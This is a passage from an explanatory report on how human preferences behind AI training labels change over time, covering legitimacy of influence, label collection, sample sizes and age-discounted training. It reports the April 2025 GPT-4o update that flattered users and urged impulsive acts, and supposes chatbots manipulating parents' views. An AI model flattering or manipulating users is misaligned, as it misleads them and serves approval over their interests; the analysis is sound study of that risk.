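Another approach is to ask whether a preference changed in an acceptable way. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that when AI influences preferences, the changes should rest on good evidence, hold up when people reflect on them, and stay within limits that guard against manipulation. They would still allow some influence, and point out that people already shape preferences deliberately when schools teach fairness and health campaigns make smoking less attractive.

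Checking whether people changed their minds because of good information works best for ruling changes out. If parents turned against phones because of an invented news story, the developer has a strong reason to discount their new answers. Passing this test is a weaker reason to accept a change, because true information can still be one-sided. For example, a chatbot could tell parents ten true things about the harms of phones and nothing about the benefits.

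The developer should therefore also check for manipulation, which is hard to define. One warning sign is a method that would have worked equally well for any conclusion, such as a warm tone that wins users over to whatever the chatbot recommends. This sign isn't conclusive, because people also grow fond of whatever food they ate as children, and nobody calls that manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that the line between legitimate and illegitimate value change isn't obvious.

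The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed letting the people affected decide. Their test concerns nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the test works when people already know what they want and a nudge, such as a clearer sign, helps them get it. It also works when a nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. It works less well when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

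In that last case, asking people afterwards can't settle whether the influence was legitimate. Suppose one chatbot persuades parents to let their children have phones, and another persuades similar parents to refuse. A year later, 90% of each group are glad they followed the advice. Both chatbots pass the test, even though they pushed similar people in opposite directions.

Later endorsement is evidence of good influence only if bad influence would have made it less likely:

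$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{endorsed})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{endorsed})} = \frac{P(\text{endorsed}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{endorsed}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose the developer initially thinks good and bad influence are equally likely. If 90% of people endorse a good influence and 30% endorse a bad one, an endorsement makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of good influence. If 90% endorse the influence either way, the odds stay even. Regret can be more informative than endorsement. If 99% endorse a good influence and 90% endorse a bad one, an endorsement barely changes the odds, but an expression of regret makes them 10 to 1 in favour of bad influence.

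Asking people beforehand stops an influence from producing its own approval, so the developer might require them to endorse it both before and after. Pettigrew shows that an influence can pass both tests and still lead to a life the person will value very little. In one example, someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Once they adopt a child, they will value parenthood at 12 and life without children at 8. A nudge towards adoption passes both tests because they prefer parenthood at both times.

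Pettigrew proposes comparing weighted scores instead. If the present self gets a weight of ¾ and the later self ¼, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining without children scores 120, because those values would never change. Since adopting has the lower score, the nudge now fails, as it should.

The same method gives a more troubling answer for someone who doesn't want to adopt. This person values life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but after adopting would value them at 4 and 128. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and remaining without children scores 12, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge this person to adopt. Adopting wins as long as the later self has a weight of more than 1/30. The method therefore permits, at almost any weights, an influence that makes people enthusiastic enough, and the maker of a chatbot that inspires devotion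 could use the same arithmetic to defend the chatbot.

### Changes that people can't judge in advance

Prior endorsement is also limited because people may be unable to judge a change until they have lived through it. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) sets out the philosopher L. A. Paul's distinction between two ways this happens. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people something they could learn only by having that kind of experience. A personally transformative one substantially revises their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Becoming a parent can do both. On Paul's view, someone without children can't fully know what they would be choosing, and becoming a parent may also change the values by which they judge the choice.

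The usual reply is that people can learn from others who have made the same choice. This helps them predict how they will change. If most new parents become devoted to their children, someone who adopts will probably become devoted too. But knowing this doesn't tell them whether to welcome the change. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the test of later endorsement has no unique answer for such decisions, since people might be happy either way. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) adds that transformative choices limit the plans that both groups and individuals can make.

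Some transformations also have no single moment at which to ask for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them doesn't transform anyone, but a long series of such steps can. Similarly, someone who agrees to each five-minute conversation with a chatbot hasn't agreed to become someone who would rather confide in a chatbot than in a friend.

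### The dispute over adaptive preferences

Preferences that have adjusted to limited options are a particularly hard case because the people who hold them may sincerely endorse them. Jon Elster considers these preferences problematic because the lack of options shapes them without the person noticing. Elster's account explains why a patient's contentment might not show that an illness is mild. But it also casts doubt on harmless adjustments, such as when a teenager gradually stops wanting to be a professional footballer, and it doesn't apply to someone who knowingly trains themselves to accept mistreatment.

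The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks instead at the content of the preference. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, a labourer in an Indian brickyard who accepted being paid less than the men as the way things were. Nussbaum compares such lives with a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, including living in good health and working on equal terms with others. Jayamma's acceptance doesn't make her pay fair, however she came to accept it. The main objection is that somebody has to write the list, and may then use it to overrule the people it is meant to help.

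In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader keeps a standard of basic flourishing but gives a larger role to the people whose preferences are in question. Khader argues that many of them can still judge for themselves and are making the best bargain available. For example, a woman may defer to her husband because she would lose her home if she didn't. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, was formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Because outsiders may have misunderstood the bargain, Khader argues that they should respond by talking to the person and improving the options.

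For value data, Khader's approach seems the safest of the three. Elster's test requires knowledge of unconscious processes that no label records, and a developer who applied Nussbaum's list alone could discard the answers of anyone whose life looked bad from outside. Asking patients why they rate their lives highly, and what they would choose if they had more options, would show some of the reasons for their ratings. It wouldn't settle every case, because people can adapt so fully that they can't imagine the alternative.

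### Moral progress and moral drift

People often defend a change in public opinion as moral progress, which requires a standard other than recency. American support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose for decades and has fallen in recent years. If later views were always better than the ones they replaced, both the rise and the fall would be progress.

People judge the past by the beliefs they hold now. Even if moral opinion changed at random, each generation would find that the changes had led to its own views, and most people would see that as improvement. The impression that earlier people were progressing towards our views is therefore weak evidence that they were.

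Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, moral opinion progresses when it moves closer to the truth. But a developer has no independent way to measure how far a set of labels is from that truth.

A more modest standard counts a change as progress if it corrects something that people at both dates would recognise as a mistake. Suppose someone opposed same-sex marriage only because they believed it harmed children, then learned that it didn't. Their new view is better by criteria they already accepted. The same goes for someone who notices that they apply a rule to others but not to themselves. This standard can identify some changes as progress without assuming that current opinion is correct.

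Preferences can change even when neither the old nor the new ones rest on a factual or logical error. For example, one generation may value loyalty to family above personal freedom, and the next may reverse the order. People also disagree about which inconsistencies matter, and those views can also change. For such changes, the developer can report that opinion has shifted but has no neutral basis for calling the shift an improvement.

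### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to avoid much of this by dropping preferences as the target of alignment. Instead, the people affected by each AI system would negotiate norms suited to its role, and the system would be aligned with those norms. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. When raters judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful, they apply a standard for good replies rather than say what they want for themselves, so their preference labels are evidence about that standard.

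The difference matters when people would enjoy something that a system in that role shouldn't provide. Most users might say they want a chatbot to reproduce copyrighted stories. A system that maximised their satisfaction would do it, but a negotiated norm could let the copyright holders refuse.

The proposed norm for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or carry a preference over from one situation to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It leaves people room to change their values but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects the interests of others.

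An assistant that met this ideal might respond to the smartphone question by asking how the child gets home from school and what the child's friends use, then explaining the main benefits and risks and leaving the decision to the parent. Because this differs from both replies, it would matter much less whether 64% or 58% of raters favour the permissive one. The proposal's greatest strength is that the developer no longer has to turn a divided and changing public opinion into one recommendation.

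But norms for a role change too. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to doctors at another hospital in the late 1970s, and 97% preferred to tell them. The change of hospital may explain some of that gap, but the gap is so large that it probably doesn't explain all of it. An AI system that had learned the good doctor's role in 1961 would have learned to withhold cancer diagnoses from patients.

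Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect norms to change and want AI systems to adapt as they do. Someone must then decide whether a new norm is an improvement, which brings back the problem of authority. The ideal of a good assistant also forbids manipulation, so a developer who adopts it still has to say which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. Where people can't reach an agreement, the proposal allows developers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which raises the same difficulties as asking what an idealised person would want.

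Even so, norms have a practical advantage over raw preferences. A profession or a company can write its norm down, date it, give reasons for it and invite objections before changing it. The current version has authority until it is replaced, because people accept the procedure that produced it. A preference can fall from 64% to 58% without any such procedure, and the change may go unnoticed. The advantage is smaller if the company alone negotiates the norm, or if chatbots have already shaped the views of the people negotiating it.

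It also depends on raters applying the norm. A rater who marks the restrictive smartphone reply as better may be giving an opinion about phones, that children should wait for one, or a judgement about the assistant's role, that a good adviser would be cautious with a parent it doesn't know. These views can change at different times, and the developer can tell them apart only by asking raters about each.

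## Collecting labels so that later change can be detected

To find out in 2026 why raters' answers have changed since 2022, a developer needs information collected in 2022, such as whether each rater had children and how to contact them again. So the developer has to plan for change when first collecting labels.

Few have done so. Besides rarely repeating an item, the most widely used preference datasets lack varied wordings of the same item and information about timing, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared their own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022:

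| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Shows which rater gave each label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Raters' written reasons | None | One per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

A researcher who repeats an HH prompt today has only one earlier answer to compare with the new ones, and can't trace the rater who gave it. Community Alignment gives a better baseline, but ten answers to a prompt still leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so it is more useful for measuring change across many prompts than on any single one.

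### Recording the conditions of each label

The easiest step is for the developer to store more information with each label: the date, the exact prompt and replies, the version of the guidelines, the models that wrote the replies, the screen layout, and any traits of the rater that might affect the answer. For the smartphone question, those traits include whether the rater has children and whether the local schools ban phones.

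*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a template for documenting crowdsourced labels, includes a question about whether the labels may change over time. In its example about toxic tweets, the dataset makers recorded the month and year when each tweet was written and when it was labelled. They also published the instructions and invited other researchers to repeat the work.

Rosenfeld could correct for the word missing from the GSS's question on same-sex marriage only because there was a record of the exact wording. The format of the records should also stay the same from round to round. *LoStBench* (2026), which tests methods for combining the rounds of long-running studies, notes that one project changed its standards for describing data over its lifetime, which made the rounds harder to join.

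The main drawback of recording raters' traits is the risk to their privacy, since a few traits together can identify a person. The tweet dataset groups traits into broad categories so that no rater has a unique combination. The developer must choose those categories with the later analysis in mind, because a category such as "lives with others" would hide the difference between parents and people with flatmates.

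### Repeating anchor items

An anchor item is a question, such as the smartphone question, that the developer repeats unchanged in every round. A developer might keep about 20 of them.

Items that divide raters are the most informative. In the smartphone example, the permissive reply's lead in the Bradley-Terry model fell by about 0.25. The same fall would lower a reply's support from 95% to only about 94%, and the developer would need about 4,600 raters in each round to detect it, compared with about 1,030 for the smartphone question.

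The two replies must also differ in how they reflect the value that might change. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that reflected traditional values. If raters became more traditional, researchers could hardly detect it from labels on such replies. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

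A few anchor items should have answers that are unlikely to change, such as a choice between a correct sum and an incorrect one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch drift among raters. If the share choosing the correct sum falls from 97% to 90%, the raters are probably less careful or the new screen is confusing. The developer should then be suspicious of changes in the other items too.

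Anchor items go out of date. If the permissive reply recommends a particular phone from 2022, raters in 2026 may mark it down for that reason alone. When the developer updates the reply, it should show the old version to a random half of the raters and the new version to the other half for one round. The difference between the two halves' ratings measures the effect of the edit. The same method works for new guidelines, and each use requires one extra sample of raters.

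### How many raters a comparison needs

To detect a change of size $d$ in the share who prefer a reply, the developer needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,V}{d^2}$$

raters in each round. The two $z$ values depend on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and gives 1.96. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size $d$, and gives 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

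$V$ measures how much individual answers vary. With different raters in each round, and shares of $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$V = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$$

For a fall from 64% to 58%, $V$ is 0.230 + 0.244 = 0.474. Dividing 7.85 × 0.474 by 0.06² gives about 1,030 raters in each round, or 2,060 people in all.

If the same people answer both times and a share $s$ of them give a different answer, then

$$V = s - d^2$$

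With $s$ at 25%, $V$ is 0.246 and the developer needs about 540 people, each asked twice. The panel is smaller because most people repeat their earlier answer, so chance causes less of the variation between rounds. If each person's two answers were unrelated, about 48% would differ, and the panel would also need 1,030 people.

| Fall in support | Raters in each of two separate samples | Panel members, if 25% change their answer |
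|---|---|---|
| 64% to 61% | 4,080 | 2,170 |
| 64% to 58% | 1,030 | 540 |
| 64% to 54% | 380 | 190 |

Zhang and colleagues' raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a comparison takes three minutes, each label costs $1.40 to $4.50 in pay. For one anchor item, two separate samples would cost about $2,900 to $9,300, and the panel about $1,500 to $4,900. These totals exclude any vendor fees and the cost of keeping in touch with panel members.

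If 1,030 raters spent an hour each on 20 anchor items, the pay would be about $29,000 to $93,000 a round. A cheaper option is to test only the average across the items. One rater's answers to different items tend to be related, so $m$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 items and a correlation of 0.1, each rater is worth about 6.9. About 150 raters a round could then detect a 6-point change in the average, for $4,200 to $13,500. This works as a general alarm, but it will miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

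### Keeping a panel alongside fresh samples

A panel needs more recruits than the formula gives because people drop out. Bursztyn and colleagues lost about a quarter of their sample within months. If 40% of a panel leaves over four years, the developer must recruit 900 people to finish with 540.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. Suppose support falls by 6 points among the 60% who stay and doesn't change among the 40% who leave. The true fall is 3.6 points, but the panel shows 6.

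Practice can also change raters' answers. A rater who has judged thousands of replies may notice faults that an ordinary user would miss, or may tire of a certain style. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on raters' preferences as an open question.

For these reasons, the developer should also give the anchor items to new raters in every round. Suppose 58% of the panel prefers the permissive reply in 2026, compared with 61% of new raters recruited in the same way. The 3-point gap could come from practice or from dropout. To help tell which, the developer can check the 2022 answers of the people who left. If 64% of them preferred the permissive reply, the same share as among those who stayed, practice is the more likely explanation. But confirming a 3-point gap on one item takes about 4,000 people in each group, so the developer should look for the same pattern across many items.

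*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides a panel dataset that follows several of these practices. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, each time rating the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also named an event they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences that it might affect, and rated those six again afterwards. The dataset includes their written explanations of changes.

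Li and colleagues' data cover only people who completed every survey. About 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40, so the data may represent raters better than the public. The researchers published participants' traits only as totals, which protects privacy but prevents others from checking whether, for example, married people changed more than single people.

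Some people already have dated records of their own behaviour. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,834 chatbot messages that 52 people donated from their histories, the earliest from December 2022. Because more people appeared in the later data, the researchers compared each person with their own earlier messages. Among personal questions, the odds that someone asked the chatbot for a verdict, a decision or a finished message, rather than for help working one out, rose by about 40% a year. Such requests did not clearly rise as a share of all messages.

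Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their own most common type of request. People's memories are therefore a poor substitute for dated records, although some participants may have understood the categories differently from the researchers. Donation also selects for people willing to share, since 87 of the 139 people who qualified did not complete the study.

### Private answers and written reasons

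In every round, the developer should randomly assign some raters to answer anonymously. A gap between private and public answers in 2026 is much easier to interpret if the developer knows how large the gap was in 2022. However, anonymity makes it harder to follow raters over time, unless an outside organisation holds the codes that link their answers.

Raters' written reasons help distinguish different causes of the same label. A rater who writes "his school bans them anyway" is responding to circumstances, while one who writes "all the other parents are waiting" may be following a norm. Raters should write their reasons after choosing a reply, because listing reasons first can change the choice.

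Reasons take time to write, so the developer can save money by asking for them selectively. Li and colleagues let people explain a rating when it differed by at least two points from their own earlier forecast. But people can invent a reason for a random change, so the developer should also ask for reasons from some raters whose answers stayed the same. If these raters mention the school ban as often as those whose answers changed, the ban is a less convincing explanation for the change.

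### Choosing a trigger in advance

The developer should decide before each round how large a change will trigger new collection. A developer who decides afterward may choose a threshold that supports what they already wanted to do. Li and colleagues' data show how much the threshold matters. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six related ratings moved by at least three points, which happened after 17.5% of events. The figure would have been 70% with a threshold of one point and 7% with a threshold of four.

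Some of those ratings would have changed even without an event. A researcher could estimate how many by looking at the people whose planned event was cancelled or postponed, whom Li and colleagues left out of their main estimate.

Statistical significance alone is a poor trigger, because with 100,000 raters in each round, a fall of half a point would be significant but would hardly affect a chatbot's advice. The trigger should also be smaller than the change the developer wants to catch. If support really falls by 6 points, sampling error will make the measured fall smaller than 6 about half the time, so a 6-point trigger would miss about half of such changes. With 1,030 raters in each round, a trigger of about 4.2 points catches 80% of 6-point falls and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when support hasn't changed.

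False alarms add up across items. If nothing has changed and 20 anchor items vary independently, the chance that at least one sets off an alarm is 64%. Lowering each item's false-alarm rate to 0.25% would prevent most of these alarms but would require about 1,970 raters in each round. It is cheaper to repeat only the items that set off an alarm, with new raters, and to act if the change appears again.

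### Immediate and delayed judgement

Raters usually judge a reply within minutes of reading it. A parent who follows the permissive reply might think it excellent that evening but regret following it six months later, when the child is sleeping badly. A developer who collects only immediate labels won't learn about that regret.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose asking people to judge a reply once when they receive it and again after they have had a chance to act on it. They built a browser extension, BITE, that asks for ratings on a five-point scale when someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. If the person later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the original conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks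 permission to share the websites they visited in between.

In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 eligible conversations and rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed 40 times and fell in 32 of those cases. Relevance ratings changed 54 times and fell in 36. Some participants had checked the chatbot's answer or tried it out. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

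The trial shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence that people generally come to trust replies less. The researchers tested five measures, and only the change in trust was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). They also did not measure the noise floor. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, random variation alone would produce more falls than rises. The surveys may also have influenced people, since one participant said the repeated questions made them more aware of the chatbot's flattery.

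Participants earned $40 to $100 each, or about $4.50 to $11 for every conversation rated twice. A larger study could vary the delay between ratings at random and ask some people to rate again before they had acted on the reply. It should also record what happened between the two ratings, because a parent whose child loses the phone in the first week may give a lower rating to advice that was sound when the chatbot gave it.

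A quicker option is to ask raters to consider a longer-term goal when they first choose. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of replies to personal questions. One reply gave a direct interpretation or decision, while the other came from a model the researchers had retrained to leave more of the thinking to the user. When people chose the reply they would prefer, they picked the less directive one 46% of the time. A separate group, told to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation and reach their own interpretation, picked it 53% of the time.

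The difference was 7.5 points, with a margin of error of 5.4, so the question clearly affected the answers. It is less certain that the question reversed the majority, because 53% is within chance of an even split. Everyone answered immediately, so the study can't show what people would think later. It also doesn't show how many people have that goal. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their messages, 22 leaned towards wanting help to reach their own conclusions, 6 leaned towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

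A developer should store the question and the delay with each label. Otherwise, changing the question from "which do you prefer?" to "which would help you think it through?" could look like a 7-point change in preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how misleading immediate approval can be when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

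The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable replies.

Before the launch, the new version did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

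OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good, and that it would give some models to volunteers for feedback before launch.

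This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Delayed ratings would have caught the problem only if users had come to dislike the flattery, and OpenAI published no data on whether they did. A user may stay satisfied for months after a chatbot encourages them in a bad decision. The expert testers noticed something that did not show up in the user trial, which is a good reason to collect expert judgements separately instead of averaging them with users' ratings.

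## Training on labels of different ages

Suppose the developer has labels from every month between 2022 and 2026 and wants to train a new reward model. The simplest option is to pool them all. The developer could also drop labels older than some cut-off, weight older labels less, give the model the date or circumstances of each label, or work out which preferences have changed and discard only the labels about those.

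Old labels can be worth keeping even after opinion has changed. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 smartphone labels from 2022, when 64% of raters preferred the permissive reply, and 100 from 2026, when 58% did. Pooling them gives an estimate of about 63.5%, which is 5.5 percentage points too high for 2026. Using only the 2026 labels gives the right answer on average, but with so few labels the estimate will typically be off by about 5 points, so dropping the old labels is only slightly better. With 50 new labels, the typical error rises to 7 points and pooling is better.

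### Discounting labels by age

Discounting older labels is a compromise between pooling them with newer ones and dropping them. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) build discounting into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and call the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

It starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards depend on the time step $t$:

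$$P(A \succ B \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,t) - r(B,t))}}$$

The permissive smartphone reply can therefore have a lead of 0.575 in 2022 and 0.323 in 2026, and both figures can be correct.

The developer wants to estimate the rewards at the present step, $T$, and has labels from steps 1 to $T-1$. NS-DPO fits one set of rewards for the present, rather than one for every past step, and multiplies the penalty for each label from step $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from step $T-1$, get a weight of 1. Labels one step older get $\gamma$, those two steps older get $\gamma^2$, and so on.

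The last step is the same as in ordinary DPO. The method compares how likely the model in training is to write a reply with how likely a fixed reference model is to write it, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the reply's reward. The quantity to minimise is then

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(a_i')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i')}\right)$$

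Here $a_i$ is the preferred reply and $a_i'$ the rejected one, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to a reply, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\tau$ sets the scale of the rewards. Every label still moves the model towards the reply that the rater preferred, but an older label has less effect. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1 and NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

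With monthly steps and $\gamma$ at 0.95, a label 24 months older than the newest has a weight of $0.95^{24}$, or about 0.29, and one 48 months older has a weight of 0.085. If the developer has equal numbers of new and 48-month-old smartphone labels, discounting gives a share of 58.5%, while pooling gives 61%.

The cost is a loss of precision. A set of weighted labels is about as precise as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ equally weighted ones. For a long history with the same number of labels each month, this works out as

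$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1.95}{0.05} = 39 \text{ months}$$

Ten years of labels would therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 39 months of equally weighted labels. The estimate also lags behind a steady change, because the weighted average age of the labels is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 19 months. If support falls by 1.5 points a year, the estimate will be about 2.4 points too high.

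The effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on the length of a step. With weekly steps, $\gamma = 0.95$ would give a two-year-old label a weight of less than 0.005. Son and colleagues derive a suitable value for a simplified class of models, but it depends on an upper limit for the total change in preferences, which a developer rarely knows. Their guarantee, which limits how far the trained model falls short of the best one, also improves slowly with more data. Halving that limit takes about 16 times as many labels, compared with four times when preferences are fixed.

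### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues had no dataset in which the same people's preferences had changed over time, so they simulated the change. In one test, the source of the labels shifted gradually from Americans' answers to survey questions about global issues to answers from people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In another, they used one reward model, PairRM, to pick the preferred replies before a certain step and a different one, ArmoRM, afterwards. A third test switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety.

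They trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on each dataset and measured how often it gave the higher reward to the reply preferred at the final date. On the survey questions, NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%. In the tests where preferences switched suddenly, NS-DPO's lead reached 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

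The weights explain the large lead. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the new labels have 65% of the total weight.

These are good tests of whether the method works as designed, but weak evidence that it would help with real labels. The most extreme versions reversed 90% or more of the preferences, and Son and colleagues say the two methods matched when the switch reversed 70% or fewer. The fall from 64% to 58% on the smartphone question didn't reverse the majority preference, so their accuracy measure wouldn't detect it. In the helpfulness and safety test, they also chose $\gamma$ using the date of the switch, which a developer would have to guess.

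Dropping old labels can work nearly as well as discounting them. In a smaller test with artificial data, training only on recent labels eventually reached accuracy similar to that of NS-DPO, but it took longer and its accuracy depended more on the cut-off than NS-DPO's did on the discount factor $\gamma$. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

### Where discounting by age goes wrong

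Discounting assumes that newer labels are a better guide to the present, which fails just after a temporary shift in preferences. Suppose support for the permissive reply is steady at 60% for 45 months, then drops to 40% for three months after a widely reported accident involving a child and a phone. Pooling all 48 months gives 58.8%. Discounting gives 56.9% with $\gamma$ at 0.95 and about 50% with $\gamma$ at 0.8. If support recovers the next month, the developer who discounted most will have the least accurate model.

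Weighting labels by age also works poorly for rare topics. Suppose the dataset has 40 labels on how to write to a bereaved colleague, all from 2022. At a weight of 0.085 each, they count for about as much as 3.4 new labels. A reward model uses the same parameters for many topics, so thousands of recent labels about other things can override these 40, even though nobody's view of condolence letters has changed. A fixed age cut-off would remove all 40. One remedy is to measure a label's age from the newest label on the same topic rather than the newest in the whole dataset.

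The third failure is that discounting can favor labels shaped by manipulation. If chatbots have pushed parents towards one kind of advice for several years, the newest labels reflect that influence most and also get the most weight. Labels from before chatbots became popular are the best record of what parents thought without them, but discounting gives those labels almost no weight. NS-DPO would fit the model to this change just as it would to one caused by better evidence.

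### Noise and drifting standards

Discounting labels by age wastes data when conflicting labels come from unstable answers, because the newer answers are no more reliable than the older ones. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, 48 months of labels are about as useful as 33 months without discounting.

Noise-robust training is a better fit. It assumes that raters give the opposite of their usual answer at a known rate $e$ and adjusts the loss to compensate. For a single pair of replies, this is the usual correction for random errors, which turns a recorded share $q$ into

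$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

When preferences have really changed, noise-robust training can move a model further from what raters now prefer. Suppose 80% of 800 old labels favour one reply, but only 20% of 200 new labels do. The pooled share is 68%, and noise-robust training with an assumed error rate of 10% raises it to 72.5%, because it treats the changed preferences as labelling errors.

Noise and changing standards can also occur together, even within minutes. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used data from 50 people who scored a computer player continuously for 5 to 10 minutes as it learned simple games. They argue that people first reward a player for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal. Their method compares only moments within the same five-second window, so a slow change in standards cancels out. It counts two moments as tied if their scores differ by less than 5% of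 the scale. To reduce noise, it trains a reward model for each person and combines their outputs by voting.

The comparisons within windows worked better than training on raw scores when people gave good feedback, and the voting version did well across a wider range of people. The evidence that people's standards changed is less clear, because Ji and Chen show that people gave very different scores to similar behaviour, but careless scoring would produce the same result. A developer with scores from several years could apply the window method by comparing only replies that the same rater scored on the same day.

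### Giving the model the date or the circumstances

The developer can also keep all the labels at full weight and add the date to each prompt. In principle, the model could then learn that 64% preferred the permissive reply in 2022 and 58% in 2026. Son and colleagues tried this on their survey data and found no meaningful improvement over ordinary DPO, possibly because the test date was later than every training date, so the model had to extend a trend.

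Recording the circumstances is more promising when they caused the change. If each label shows whether the local schools ban phones, a reward model can learn one answer for places with a ban and another for places without one. The 2022 labels then remain useful for parents whose schools allow phones. The date alone isn't enough, since two districts can have different phone rules in the same year.

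The developer could also avoid retraining by showing the reward model a few recent labels each time it scores a reply, so it can infer current preferences from them. Sun, Xu and Wei prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) that a simple version of this can fail. If each example records only which reply the person chose, their model's predictions stay wrong for some people even with unlimited examples. Also recording how long the person took to choose solves the problem in their analysis, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong.

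The proof covers a model with a single, simplified layer. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that choices alone are not enough to recover the rewards, but under the Bradley-Terry model a standard regression could recover them from enough varied choices. The failure therefore comes from how their model processes the examples, and a larger model might not share it. Even so, response times are easy to record, and a developer who didn't record them in 2022 can't obtain them now.

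### Forgetting only what changed

A person who used to like short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting by age weakens the evidence for both preferences. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a system that forgets selectively. For each user, it chooses one of several candidate replies, sees the user's rating, and updates a small model that predicts ratings. It picks the reply with the highest value of

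$$\mu + c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma$$

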